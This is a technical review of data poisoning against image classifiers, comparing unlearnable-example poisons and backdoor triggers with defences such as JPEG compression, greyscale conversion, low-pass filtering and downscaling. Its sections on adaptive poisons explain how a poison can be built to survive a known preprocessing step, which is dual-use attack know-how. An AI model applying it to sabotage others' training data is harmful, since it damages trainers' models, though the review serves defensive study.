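JPEG compression worked well against eleven of the twelve poisons. Accuracy with a ResNet-18 was between 78.9% and 81.6%, and a network of another design gave similar figures. The exception was CUDA, which applies a different small filter to each class of images instead of adding noise. JPEG raised accuracy against it from 25.48% to only 43.31%, and converting the images to greyscale gave no useful improvement.

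Greyscale is less dependable than the 2023 table suggests. Wang and colleagues confirmed that it works against the error-minimising poison, measuring 89.09% accuracy. For the robust version of that poison, which adds resistance to adversarial training, they measured 66.16%, far below the 92.84% that Liu and colleagues reported in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*. That paper also reports lower accuracy under the robust poison in other tests. It was 73.38% when the test images were converted to grey as well, and between 66% and 78% on other convolutional networks. Greyscale probably removes much of the robust poison's effect, but not all of it.

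JPEG compression also weakens a newer, more elaborate poison. In *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024) hide an entire picture inside each training image, on the theory that shapes are harder to remove than noise. They report an average accuracy of 33.01% on CIFAR-10 across common countermeasures, lower than for any competing poison. In Wang and colleagues' test, models trained on these images reached only 14.03% accuracy with greyscale but 81.19% with JPEG, so the low average offers little protection if the trainer can choose the countermeasure.

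*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) also tested JPEG compression on several poisons, including its own, and reports an average accuracy improvement of 38%. Poisons designed with compression in mind can withstand it better, and Liu and colleagues had already found the same for greyscale conversion.

### More classes and larger photographs

JPEG compression reduces accuracy more when the task is harder. CIFAR-100 has the same small images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and there Liu and colleagues found that JPEG cut the accuracy of a model trained on clean data from 77.44% to 57.79%. Greyscale cut it to 71.79%. Under the error-minimising poison, JPEG raised accuracy from 7.25% to 56.01%, and greyscale raised it to 67.46%. Both results are close to those of clean models trained with the same processing, but accuracy with JPEG is still about 20 points below that of a clean model trained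 without it.

One CIFAR-100 result is almost certainly a mistake. The study lists 83.77% for the targeted adversarial poison with JPEG, which is 26 points above the clean model with the same compression and also higher than the clean model without compression. The CIFAR-10 figure for this poison is 83.87%, so somebody may have copied a number from the wrong table.

Larger photographs are a more serious problem for the defence. Liu and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the images from 100 ImageNet classes, where a clean model reached 62.04%, or about 58% with either treatment:

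| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 31.52 | 49.78 | 49.88 |
| Robust error-minimising | 11.12 | 44.70 | 18.16 |
| Targeted adversarial | 24.64 | 24.30 | 44.74 |
| Synthetic separable | 26.32 | 31.42 | 30.78 |

Liu and colleagues are generous in saying that these results confirm the general effectiveness of ISS. Even in the best case, accuracy stays more than eight points below that of the matching clean model, and JPEG does little against the robust error-minimising poison, although it largely undid that poison on CIFAR-10.

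Wang and colleagues found the same weakness on their own 100-class ImageNet subset. Under the robust poison, accuracy rose from 20.93% without a defence to 24.23% with JPEG and 41.55% with greyscale. Under the synthetic separable poison, JPEG raised accuracy from 19.39% to 52.35%, a much better result than in the original study. JPEG was unreliable on larger images in both papers, but the poisons it failed to stop differed.

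A larger perturbation budget may also help the poisoner, though the evidence is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and report 60.85% accuracy with greyscale and 63.44% with JPEG under the error-minimising poison, but an appendix to their paper gives 80.60% and 84.32% for the same setting. The larger budget did not make the targeted adversarial poison more effective, and JPEG still restored accuracy to 84.19%.

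### Would downscaling do the same?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares a model trained on shrunken copies of availability-poisoned images with one trained on clean images of the same size. None of the defences in the studies by Liu et al. and Wang et al. reduces the number of pixels. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a shared benchmark, APBench, as covering 11 poisons, 8 defences and 4 kinds of augmentation, but its summary of the benchmark does not mention resizing.

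JPEG results can't fill the gap, because JPEG at quality 10 does something that averaging pixels doesn't. Liu and colleagues varied the quality on CIFAR-10 and measured these clean accuracies, in percent:

| Poison | Quality 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.38 | 89.49 | 90.80 | 91.85 | 93.06 |
| Error-minimising | 81.50 | 70.48 | 54.22 | 42.23 | 21.98 |
| Robust error-minimising | 82.28 | 77.73 | 71.19 | 63.39 | 37.89 |
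| Targeted adversarial | 83.87 | 84.82 | 77.98 | 57.45 | 11.97 |
| Self-ensemble | 84.37 | 87.57 | 82.25 | 59.09 | 8.06 |
| Autoregressive | 85.15 | 89.17 | 86.11 | 80.01 | 54.41 |

The three poisons made of fine texture are weakest around quality 30, where the model also keeps more of its ordinary accuracy. Countering the two error-minimising poisons, whose patterns are coarse, requires the harshest setting. JPEG's rounding explains the difference. With the tables that most JPEG software uses, quality 10 stores a block's average brightness in steps of 10 levels, which is more than the poison's maximum change of 8 levels. At quality 90, the step is less than half a level. Harsh JPEG therefore disturbs even broad, flat patterns, which downscaling would preserve.

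This may also help explain the weaker results on ImageNet. Rounding errors vary from block to block, so if a pattern extends over many blocks, a network can partly average them out. A CIFAR-10 image has 16 blocks for brightness, and a 224-pixel image has 784. No experiment has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the error-minimising poison, which JPEG weakened on both datasets.

Smoothing filters are closer to downscaling because they average neighbouring pixels, though they don't discard any. Liu and colleagues tried three on CIFAR-10, each with a 3-by-3 window. With the mean filter, accuracy was 20.60% under the error-minimising poison, slightly lower than with no defence, and 21.82% under the targeted adversarial poison. However, the clean model trained on mean-filtered images reached only 45.32%, probably because its training images were blurred and its test images were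 sharp. Relative to that baseline, the filter fully undid the autoregressive poison, with accuracy of 45.15%, but didn't help against the error-minimising one. The baseline is itself questionable, because the model poisoned with TensorClog scored 72.25% with the same filter, far above the clean model.

The Gaussian column gives almost no evidence about whether real blurring would help, although accuracy is only 12.41% under the error-minimising poison and 9.26% under the targeted adversarial one. Liu and colleagues set the width of the blur to 0.1. If that is in pixels, as is usual, the filter gives each neighbouring pixel a weight of about $e^{-50}$ and leaves the image practically unchanged. The clean model's 94.17% accuracy fits this reading.

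The median filter lowered clean accuracy to 85.94%. It almost completely undid the one-pixel poison, raising accuracy to 85.16%, and raised accuracy under the autoregressive poison to 70.96%. Accuracy under most of the other poisons stayed below 50%. The filter's success against a single extreme pixel doesn't carry over to downscaling, because downscaling averages pixels.

In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the best available substitute for a downscaling test. They passed poisoned images through a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cutoff, and trained on the filtered images. Their cutoff was half the highest frequency along each side of the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, this leaves at most 8 cycles per row, which is also the most a row of 16 pixels can represent. The filtered images are still 32 pixels on each side, but they contain about as much detail as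 copies shrunk to 16 by 16 with good anti-aliasing.

A ResNet-18 trained on clean, filtered CIFAR-10 images reached 90.41%. These are the results for five poisons, in percent:

| Poison | Unfiltered | Low-pass filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 23.56 |
| Synthetic separable | 13.54 | 54.16 |
| Transferable | 10.03 | 52.16 |
| Game | 13.25 | 41.97 |
| Provable | 10.62 | 23.60 |

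Cai and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of existing poisons collapses under low-pass filtering. A rise in accuracy from 13% to 54% is a serious loss of protection for someone who wants to protect photographs, but it is still a failure for a trainer who wants a working model, since even the best result is 36 points below the clean one. The error-minimising poison hardly weakened, as one would expect from its coarse patterns. The synthetic separable poison is also coarse but lost much more of its effect, so whether a poison is coarse or fine does not predict every outcome.

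The outcome also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, filtering raised accuracy under the provable poison from 2.62% to 56.23%, near the clean model's 63.20%. On house-number photographs, where the clean model scored 95.93%, all five poisons kept accuracy below 23%.

How to interpret these results depends on whether the test images were filtered too. Cai and colleagues describe the test set only as clean. In a separate experiment, they report scores for CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text, before any further training. It scored 79.21% in one setting and 75.63% in the other, so the test images must have differed. If they also filtered the test images in the main experiment, their results avoid the mismatch between training and test images that hurt the mean filter's results, and are a better guide for a trainer who shrinks all images consistently.

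Cai and colleagues also combined the low-pass filter with JPEG, which helps separate the effect of losing detail from that of coarse rounding. Under the error-minimising poison, the filter with JPEG at quality 90 gave an accuracy of 25.48%, hardly more than the filter alone. At quality 10, accuracy was 81.93%, almost equal to the clean model's 82.24%. The filter had already removed the fine detail in both cases, so the coarse rounding must have caused the difference. Halving the resolution of CIFAR-10 images would therefore probably leave most of this poison's effect.

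## Can poisons that fill a whole dataset be made to survive compression?

A poisoner who expects compression can design poisons to survive it. This is easy for greyscale conversion but much harder for harsh JPEG compression, where the poisons that survive best on CIFAR-10 all exceed the usual limit on pixel changes of 8 levels. Downscaling is probably closer to greyscale conversion, because averaging leaves some patterns completely intact and a poisoner can work out which ones.

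### Designing for a known transformation

The most general method is to run the expected transformation inside the poisoner's own optimisation. An ordinary error-minimising poison lowers the surrogate's loss on the poisoned images. The adapted version lowers the loss on those images as they will look after the trainer has processed them:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(f(g(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i)\big]$$

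Here $g$ is again the trainer's treatment and $f$ is the surrogate. A poisoner who doesn't know which treatment to expect averages over several choices of $g$ during the optimisation.

To improve a perturbation, the optimiser needs the slope, which is how much the loss changes when a pixel changes slightly. Averaging and greyscale conversion are weighted sums, so their slopes are simple. JPEG is harder because it rounds. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives the optimiser no direction. Poisoners either use "differentiable JPEG", which replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation, or run the real encoder but compute the slope as though it had left the image unchanged. Both methods only estimate how JPEG's output changes with the pixel.

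A second method is to put the signal in content that the transformation has to keep. Against greyscale conversion, that means changing all three colours equally. For downscaling, suppose the trainer replaces each block of $k$ by $k$ pixels with its average. The poisoner can compute a small perturbation $\eta$ for the shrunken photograph, then enlarge it by copying each value into a whole block. Writing $u(\eta)$ for the enlarged version, and leaving aside rounding and pixels that are already black or white,

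$$g\big(x+u(\eta)\big)=g(x)+\eta$$

The trainer's small image then contains exactly the perturbation the poisoner designed for it, and the change to the large photograph stays within the same budget. Poisoning large photographs that the trainer will shrink is therefore no harder than poisoning small ones, and the CIFAR-10 results show that 32-by-32 images are easy to poison. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not from an experiment. In practice, random crops vary the scale and position of the averaging grid, so a poisoner would do better with patches several blocks wide.

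### What adaptation costs

Every operation leaves the poisoner with fewer patterns to choose from. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Greyscale conversion leaves 1,024 independent values, halving the width and height leaves 768, and doing both leaves 256. Ten classes need only ten distinguishable patterns, so even 256 values may be plenty. The restriction matters when only a few values remain, or when the remaining values vary so much between ordinary photographs that a change of 8 levels doesn't stand out.

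Moving a poison's signal into coarser patterns to protect it from compression may also make it more noticeable. Downscaling and mild JPEG compression remove fine detail first, but Meng and colleagues cite earlier work on hiding images inside other images, which found that changes to fine detail are harder to detect than changes to coarse patterns.

### The first adaptive test

Liu and colleagues tried both methods against their own defence, Image Shortcut Squeezing. For the first, they built greyscale conversion, differentiable JPEG or both into the optimisation of the error-minimising poison. These are the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, with JPEG at quality 10:

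| Poison | Budget (levels) | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 |
| Greyscale-aware | 8 | 17.81 | 16.60 | 76.71 | 74.16 |
| JPEG-aware | 8 | 17.11 | 89.18 | 83.11 | 82.85 |
| Aware of both | 8 | 48.93 | 46.29 | 69.48 | 66.26 |
| Original | 16 | 19.32 | 80.60 | 84.32 | 82.12 |
| Greyscale-aware | 16 | 10.01 | 12.14 | 50.14 | 52.07 |
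| JPEG-aware | 16 | 21.63 | 64.83 | 68.21 | 81.22 |
| Aware of both | 16 | 19.71 | 22.68 | 28.94 | 30.51 |

At 8 levels, the greyscale-aware poison defeats greyscale conversion and loses no strength when there is no defence. The JPEG-aware poison fails, since accuracy under JPEG is slightly higher than with the original poison. Using the real encoder with the simplified slope doesn't help either, with accuracy at 83.70%. The poison aware of both treatments lowers accuracy under the combined defence from 83.06% to 66.26%, but it is much weaker when there is no defence.

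The last row of the results at 16 levels does not follow the earlier pattern, although Liu and colleagues describe these results as doing so. The poison in that row, made with both treatments in mind, holds accuracy to 30.51% under the combined defence and is about as strong as the original when there is no defence. With twice the budget, a poison can apparently survive harsh compression. The result needs repeating, because the paper's main text gives quite different figures for the original poison at this budget. A change of 16 levels is also easier to see.

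Oddly, the greyscale-aware poison in the table does more damage under JPEG than the JPEG-aware one at both budgets. The smooth approximation may have led the optimiser to a poor solution. If so, poisons can survive JPEG more easily than the 8-level results indicate. Liu and colleagues suggest that optimising over several quality settings might work better, and they expect better adaptive poisons to get past their defence.

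For the second method, they modified the synthetic separable poison, which adds coarse patches of random colour. They enlarged the patches to 16 by 16 pixels so that JPEG would remove less of them, and made the three colour channels equal so that greyscale conversion would have no effect. The modified poison failed even without any defence, with accuracy at 93.01%, compared with 19.07% for the original poison.

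This result shows that a poison can lose much of its effect when it has too few patterns available. A CIFAR-10 image holds only four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the signal is only four brightness values. The poison's budget caps the total change to an image at the equivalent of about 4.6 levels per colour value. The four quarters of ordinary photographs differ in brightness by far more than that, so the network probably found the objects easier to learn than the patches. The patches were also larger than they needed to be to survive downscaling, since blocks of 2 by 2 pixels would survive a halving of the resolution if they lined up with the grid.

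Differentiable JPEG has remained in use despite this poor start. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* passes every image through it while computing perturbations that make the surrogate's predictions as confident as possible. The poisoner then averages the perturbations within each class, and authorised users can subtract the result to recover usable images. At 8 levels, average accuracy over five networks on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 72.78% to 3.77%. On Baidu's EasyDL, a commercial service that doesn't reveal how it trains models, accuracy on ten ImageNet classes was 13.80% with poisoned images and 77.00% with clean ones. Neither test included a version of the poison made without the JPEG step, so the results don't show how much that step helps.

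### Hiding a picture

Later designs take different routes. These are clean accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, as reported by Meng and colleagues for deep hiding, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* for the linear poison and Wang and colleagues for the other two:

| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic deep hiding | 10.08 | 10.32 | 83.98 |
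| Perturbation-induced linearisation | 12.87 | 17.01 | 76.71 |
| Convolution-based (CUDA) | 25.48 | 22.89 | 43.31 |
| Dual-branch | 13.26 | 10.18 | 28.88 |

All four defeat greyscale conversion, but only the last two withstand JPEG at this setting.

Meng and colleagues make their poison by using an image generator to create a picture for each class and a second network to blend it into every photograph of that class. They then clip the change to 8 levels. In the version in the table, every photograph in a class hides the same picture. In another version, the hidden pictures share an outline but differ in texture. This makes the poison harder to expose but weaker, with accuracy under greyscale rising to 25.65%.

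Deep hiding survives compression much better on larger images. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, Meng and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 10 restored accuracy to between 50.50% and 53.41% for models trained on four older poisons, but to only 25.12% for deep hiding. A clean model with the same compression reached 56.83%. Meng and colleagues suspect that high-resolution images can carry more of the hidden picture. If so, extra pixels help the poisoner, which would be a reason to shrink photographs before training. They also note that they trained the blending network on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

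It is hard to predict whether shrinking images would work against this poison. The blending network splits each image into coarse and fine parts, and its training penalises changes to the coarse part. In a standard split, the coarse part is roughly a half-size copy of the image. The method therefore tries to keep the half-size image almost unchanged, which suggests that shrinking images to half size could remove much of the poison.

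By contrast, the poison survived smoothing. With a 3-by-3 median filter, the clean CIFAR-10 model reached 86.64% accuracy and the poisoned one 15.58%. With a mean filter of the same size, the poisoned model reached 10.20%, no better than guessing, although the clean model also did badly at 49.70%. A mean filter weakens fine patterns without removing them completely, and what remained was evidently enough for the poison to work. The poison also survived the random cropping and resizing of ordinary ImageNet training, where the poisoned model reached 2.42% accuracy, but some of those crops enlarge the image, so this is a weak test of shrinking.

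### A poison from a linear model

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* replaces the deep surrogate with a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of pixel values. It adjusts each perturbation so that the classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone and gets as little information as possible from the rest of the photograph. Generating the perturbations took about 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 15 hours for the robust error-minimising poison.

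The paper argues that linear patterns resist JPEG better, because its own linear poison and the synthetic separable one stayed effective across a range of quality settings. At quality 50, accuracy was 50.87% with the paper's poison and 34.72% with the separable one, compared with 87.87% for a clean model. At quality 10, the advantage nearly disappears. Accuracy was 76.71% with the paper's poison and 79.34% with the separable one, but 74.64% with the older neural tangent poison.

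Linearity may not explain the better results at milder settings either. The separable poison consists of coarse patches, and mild JPEG compression preserves coarse patterns however they were produced. The error-minimising poison is also coarse, and at quality 50 a model trained on it reached 55.12% accuracy, close to the result for the linear poison. Again, only the harshest setting restores most of the accuracy, and in this paper that setting also lowers a clean model's accuracy by about seven points.

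### Blurring instead of adding noise

CUDA applies a different filter to each class of images. It might give all the cat photographs one kind of slight blur and all the dog photographs another, and the network learns to recognise the blur. Because the filter changes each photograph according to its content, there is no fixed pattern for a trainer to find and subtract.

Filtering multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency by a factor that depends on the class. Downscaling discards the highest frequencies but leaves the scaling of the others intact, so some of the signal should remain at lower resolution. How much remains would depend on the filter, and one that affects only the finest detail would lose most of its signal.

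*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that CUDA changes CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 22 levels on average, while most competing poisons change no value by more than 8. When the researchers clipped CUDA's changes to 8 levels, the accuracy of a model trained on the poisoned images with ordinary cropping and flipping rose from 24.74% to 87.45%, only four points below a clean model. CUDA's resistance to JPEG therefore comes partly from the size of its changes, and comparing it with poisons that stay within the usual limit is unfair to them.

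### Tinting every class

The dual-branch poison of Wang and colleagues has two layers. The first is fine noise of up to 8 levels, which pushes each photograph's features towards those of another class. The second is a tint that adds one constant to every red value, another to every green value and a third to every blue value, with the same three constants for every image in a class. The researchers choose the constants by a trial-and-error search that favours tints the surrogate models respond to, while three measures of visual similarity limit how much the image may change.

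The researchers also tested each layer separately, using the same ensemble of five surrogates as for the full poison. Each layer held up better against the conversion that weakened the other. With the fine noise alone, accuracy was 9.82% after greyscale conversion and 80.65% after JPEG compression. With the tint alone, it was 64.44% after greyscale and 31.93% after JPEG.

Of the designs here, this one has the clearest reason to survive downscaling, because averaging preserves a constant tint. When the tint was the only poison and no defence was used, accuracy was 20.70%. If downscaling removed the entire fine layer and changed nothing else, the model would presumably still be too inaccurate to use.

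The tint consists of three numbers per class, fewer than the four that made the modified synthetic poison harmless. Two differences probably explain why the tint still works. It can change each colour by a different amount, and photographs vary less in colour balance than in overall brightness. It also isn't limited to 8 levels. The similarity measures limit it instead, and the fine noise is added on top. As with CUDA, part of the resistance to compression comes from a looser limit on the change.

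### How well the papers agree

Four of the papers tested the same older poisons with greyscale conversion and JPEG on CIFAR-10. These are the clean accuracies, in percent:

| Poison and treatment | Liu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, JPEG 10 | 81.50 | 84.80 | 80.94 | 78.91 |
| Robust error-minimising, JPEG 10 | 82.28 | 84.15 | 82.79 | 80.99 |
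| Error-minimising, greyscale | 93.01 | 69.29 | 89.15 | 89.09 |
| Robust error-minimising, greyscale | 92.84 | 69.83 | 69.35 | 66.16 |
| Error-minimising, JPEG 50 | 54.22 | 87.82 | 55.12 | – |

The results for harsh JPEG agree across papers to within about six points. For greyscale and milder JPEG, one paper sometimes differs from the others by 20 points or more. The two papers in the middle columns support the lower figure for the robust poison under greyscale.

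Studies disagree about how well even harsh JPEG compression works on larger images. Meng and colleagues measured 50.50% for the robust poison on their ImageNet subset at quality 10, while Liu and colleagues had found 18.16%. Meng and colleagues got 17.14% at quality 50, so different compression settings could explain the gap. If the quality 10 figure is right, JPEG works considerably better on large photographs than the 2023 study suggested, at least against poisons that don't anticipate it.

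The largest contradiction concerns orthogonal projection, the defence that removes patterns a linear classifier can use. Meng and colleagues report that it leaves accuracy under deep hiding at 10.00%. Wang and colleagues report 82.67% for the same type of network and 17.53% for a VGG-19, an older design. The papers use different training lengths and learning rates, and may not use identical versions of each poison. A difference of a few percentage points between two poisons therefore means very little when the results come from different papers.

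### How trainers can respond

A trainer who faces the dual-branch poison can normalise the colours before applying JPEG. Adding a constant to every red value raises the red average by the same amount, so subtracting each channel's average removes the tint, except in pixels that had already reached the limit of 0 or 255. JPEG can then reduce the fine noise. When Wang and colleagues combined the two steps, accuracy rose to 67.97%, from 28.88% with JPEG alone. That is a large recovery for one extra step that takes almost no computation, but they count the result in their poison's favour because six older poisons allowed between 79% and 82% under the same treatment.

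COIN, a defence against convolution-based poisons, applies random transformations to the images so that the poison's filter no longer identifies the class. Wang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under CUDA, one such poison, from 25.48% to 72.02%. It barely helped against the error-minimising poison, where accuracy was 19.49%, so a trainer needs some idea of which poison is present or enough time to try several defences.

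Learned purification is less specialised. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. To purify a photograph, the trainer adds noise to it and has the model reconstruct a clean-looking version, ideally without the perturbation. With one such method, AVATAR, Meng and colleagues measured 87.38% accuracy under their own deep-hiding poison, only three points below a model trained on clean images purified the same way. ECLIPSE, another diffusion method, did less well against larger and smoother changes, reaching 57.49% under the dual-branch poison and 34.18% under CUDA in tests by Wang and colleagues. This makes sense because a slight tint or blur doesn't resemble noise and is common in ordinary photographs.

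Purification also needs a generator that has learned from clean images. A trainer with enough clean images to build one may not need the poisoned dataset, although a suitable public model would avoid this problem. Meng and colleagues also mention a method that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Limiting how much information the code can hold makes the method similar to JPEG, except that the network learns what to discard, whereas JPEG uses a fixed table.

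Adversarial augmentation keeps the original images but makes training harder by applying strong random alterations to each one. It favours the altered versions on which the model currently does worst, so a simple shortcut is less likely to work every time. Reported results vary widely. Meng and colleagues report 93.16% accuracy under the autoregressive poison, while Wang and colleagues report 45.83%. Against the dual-branch poison, accuracy was 19.55% on CIFAR-10 but 49.22% on 100 ImageNet classes, where JPEG compression reached only 7.93%.

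A trainer can also do most of the training without labels, using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image. An availability poison that ties a pattern to a label therefore has less to exploit. Meng and colleagues tested one such method, SimCLR, on eight kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was between 68.59% and 73.33%, compared with 74.03% for clean images. SimCLR almost cancels the effect of the poisons, but its accuracy on clean images is 20 percentage points below that of ordinary training.

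### Who moves last

Someone who posts a poisoned photograph can't update the copies that other people have downloaded. A company that keeps those copies can try each new defence as it appears, and the poison fails if any one of them works.

Radiya-Dixit and others, who studied tools that protect portraits from face recognition, make a version of this argument. One countermeasure they propose is to wait for better recognition systems. Liu and colleagues object that this depends on future progress and is no solution today, which is true for somebody who needs a model now. But their own defence shows that waiting can work. It countered some poisons from 2019, so anyone who had stored those images could by 2023 recover most of their value with an ordinary JPEG encoder.

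A delay can still help a photographer, particularly if the pictures are most valuable while they are new. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* makes a similar argument about adversarial training, which restores most of the accuracy under its poison. The paper counts it as a practical victory if scrapers must use so much extra computation. The argument is weaker for compression, which takes little computation and recovers nearly as much accuracy.

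If a trainer always applies the same published treatment, a saboteur can move second, testing poisons against that treatment before uploading anything. The greyscale-aware poison shows how completely this can defeat a fixed defence. However, a trustworthy test set will expose the ruined model, and the trainer can then try a different treatment.

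## Does removing image detail stop backdoors and targeted poisons?

Removing detail can stop a backdoor whose trigger is a faint, fine pattern, but it should do little against a visible patch. In a 2026 study, lossy compression reduced the success of one invisible trigger on CIFAR-10 to about chance. But an attacker who controls the compression can restore that trigger, or create one that survives. For targeted poisons, most of the evidence comes from tests of flips and crops, which move detail without removing much of it.

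### Which images the trainer treats

Removing detail can interfere with a backdoor when the model learns the trigger, or later when the attacker uses it.

If the trainer treats only the training images, the model learns whatever remains of the trigger. If nothing remains, the model has no backdoor. If someone treats only the test images, the model has already learned the original trigger, so the treatment has to change the trigger so much that the model no longer recognizes it. A company that buys a finished model can only treat the test images.

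If the trainer processes the training images and the images used after training in the same way, changing the trigger isn't enough. The model learns the changed trigger, and the same changed trigger appears in use. The processing therefore has to erase the trigger or make it too weak to learn. Ordinary downscaling to a network's input size changes both sets of images alike, so it has to meet this stricter requirement to work as a defence.

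A targeted poison has no trigger, so only the training images contain anything to remove. But processing the test images would still change the photograph that the attacker wants misclassified, and even a small change to it can defeat the attack, as the feature-collision test showed with flipped photographs.

### What size and frequency predict

Downscaling doesn't change a patch's share of the image. Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels wide to 10 makes the subject unrecognisable, but a black square that was 22 pixels wide is still about one pixel wide. For a single altered pixel, even shrinking the photograph to 32 pixels wide leaves only 1/49 of the contrast, because it averages each 7-by-7 block into one pixel.

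Whether removing detail stops a faint trigger spread over the whole picture depends more on the trigger's spatial frequency than on its size. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found strong high-frequency traces in many existing triggers, across different datasets and resolutions, and could use them to detect the triggers 98.5% of the time. Averaging neighbouring pixels should weaken such triggers. But Zeng and colleagues also made smooth triggers without these traces, and averaging would mostly preserve those.

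More pixels may also let an attacker use a fainter trigger. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) makes this argument mathematically for a perceptron, a very simple classifier. In a simplified version, the attacker changes $M$ pixel values by $m$ each, and the values otherwise vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier that adds up the evidence from all of them has a signal-to-noise ratio of

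$$\frac{Mm}{\sqrt{M}\,\sigma}=\frac{\sqrt{M}\,m}{\sigma}$$

An attacker with four times as many pixels can halve the change to each and keep the same ratio. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so the real gain differs. By this argument, attackers need more visible triggers at low resolution. Backdoors are still possible there, and many successful attacks use 32-by-32 images.

Optimised clean-label perturbations are harder to predict, because the attacker computes them pixel by pixel and they can contain any mix of frequencies. Some also tolerate fading better than others. When Schwarzschild and colleagues halved the budget of one clean-label backdoor from 16 levels to 8, its success rate fell from 86% to 10%. The success rate of convex polytope, a targeted poison, fell only from 88% to 80% when they cut its budget from 25.5 levels to 8. In both cases they recomputed the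 poison for the smaller budget, which should work better than letting a finished poison fade by the same amount.

### Bigger patches, and bigger pictures

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the patch size in two backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The clean-label backdoor makes training images harder to classify and then adds a patch, so that the network relies on the patch instead. The hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training images. It makes faint changes to them until a network responds to them as it would to images with the patch, which the attacker adds only at test time. These are the success rates, in percent:

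| Patch (pixels) | Share of image area | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.9% | 86 | 20 |
| 5 by 5 | 2.4% | 97 | 33 |
| 8 by 8 | 6.3% | 100 | 69 |

A larger patch clearly helps the attacker, but these tests kept the image size fixed, while downscaling shrinks the patch and the image together. To stop the hidden-trigger backdoor, a trainer would have to remove the faint changes in the training images, and we can't tell how easy that is from the size of the patch.

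Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored models in *SoK* to compare the effects of patch size, position, colour and poisoning rate. The patches measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, so the largest covered only 0.64% of its area. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, widening a black patch in the bottom-right corner from 6% to 8% raised the attack's success rate on one network from 40% to more than 90%. With large patches, the poisoning rate had little effect on the attack's success.

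The best position for a patch depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, small black or white patches generally worked better in a corner than in the middle. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, patches worked best in the middle. No colour was best in every case.

Abad and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels to 128 and TinyImageNet images from 64 to 224, and they describe the results as higher-dimensional than the images in earlier work. Enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail, so the study can't show whether detailed photographs are easier to poison.

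Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, came closer to testing resolution. They compared CIFAR-10 with a set of 224-by-224 photographs of flowers. Their triggers were a black square in a fixed position, the same square in a random position, a faint sine wave and a faint "low-variance" pattern made from directions in which the training images vary little. These are the success rates, in percent, with Flowers first and CIFAR-10 second:

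| Trigger | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 75 / 74 | 65 / 74 | 33 / 67 |
| Random square | 64 / 61 | 58 / 53 | 15 / 43 |
| Sine wave | 24 / 90 | 18 / 63 | 14 / 79 |
| Low-variance | 26 / 55 | 6 / 6 | 12 / 16 |

The small CIFAR-10 images were no safer. The fixed-square trigger worked about equally well on both datasets with a ResNet-50, and the sine-wave trigger worked much better on CIFAR-10 with every network. The wave repeats every 40 pixels, so a 224-pixel photograph holds 5.6 cycles. An image 12 pixels wide could still represent those cycles, so downscaling alone should hardly affect this trigger.

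The datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute any of these gaps to resolution. Flowers has 4,242 images in five classes, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 in ten. The researchers replaced 10% of one class with poisoned images, which meant fewer than 100 images in Flowers but several hundred in CIFAR-10. The image sizes are also uncertain, because the paper describes a square 22 pixels wide and 22 pixels from the top and left edges, which wouldn't fit in CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images. The researchers must have enlarged those images or changed the square.

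### Shrinking only the test images

A defence called ShrinkPad makes a test image a few pixels smaller, then restores its size with a randomly placed black border. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) tested it, and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports further results on CIFAR-10. An attack that blends a trigger into the picture succeeded in 100% of attempts without a defence. Shrinking the image by 2 pixels reduced this to 40.8%, and by 4 pixels to 1.8%. Shrinking by 4 pixels reduced the success of all three attacks in the study by more than 90%.

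The downscaling in this experiment probably didn't stop the trigger by removing detail, since an image shrunk from 32 pixels to 28 keeps most of its detail. Flipping the test image left to right, which removes no detail, reduced the blended attack's success to 0.9% because the model had learned the trigger in one position and failed to recognise it in another. Flipping didn't work against a third attack, whose trigger was symmetric.

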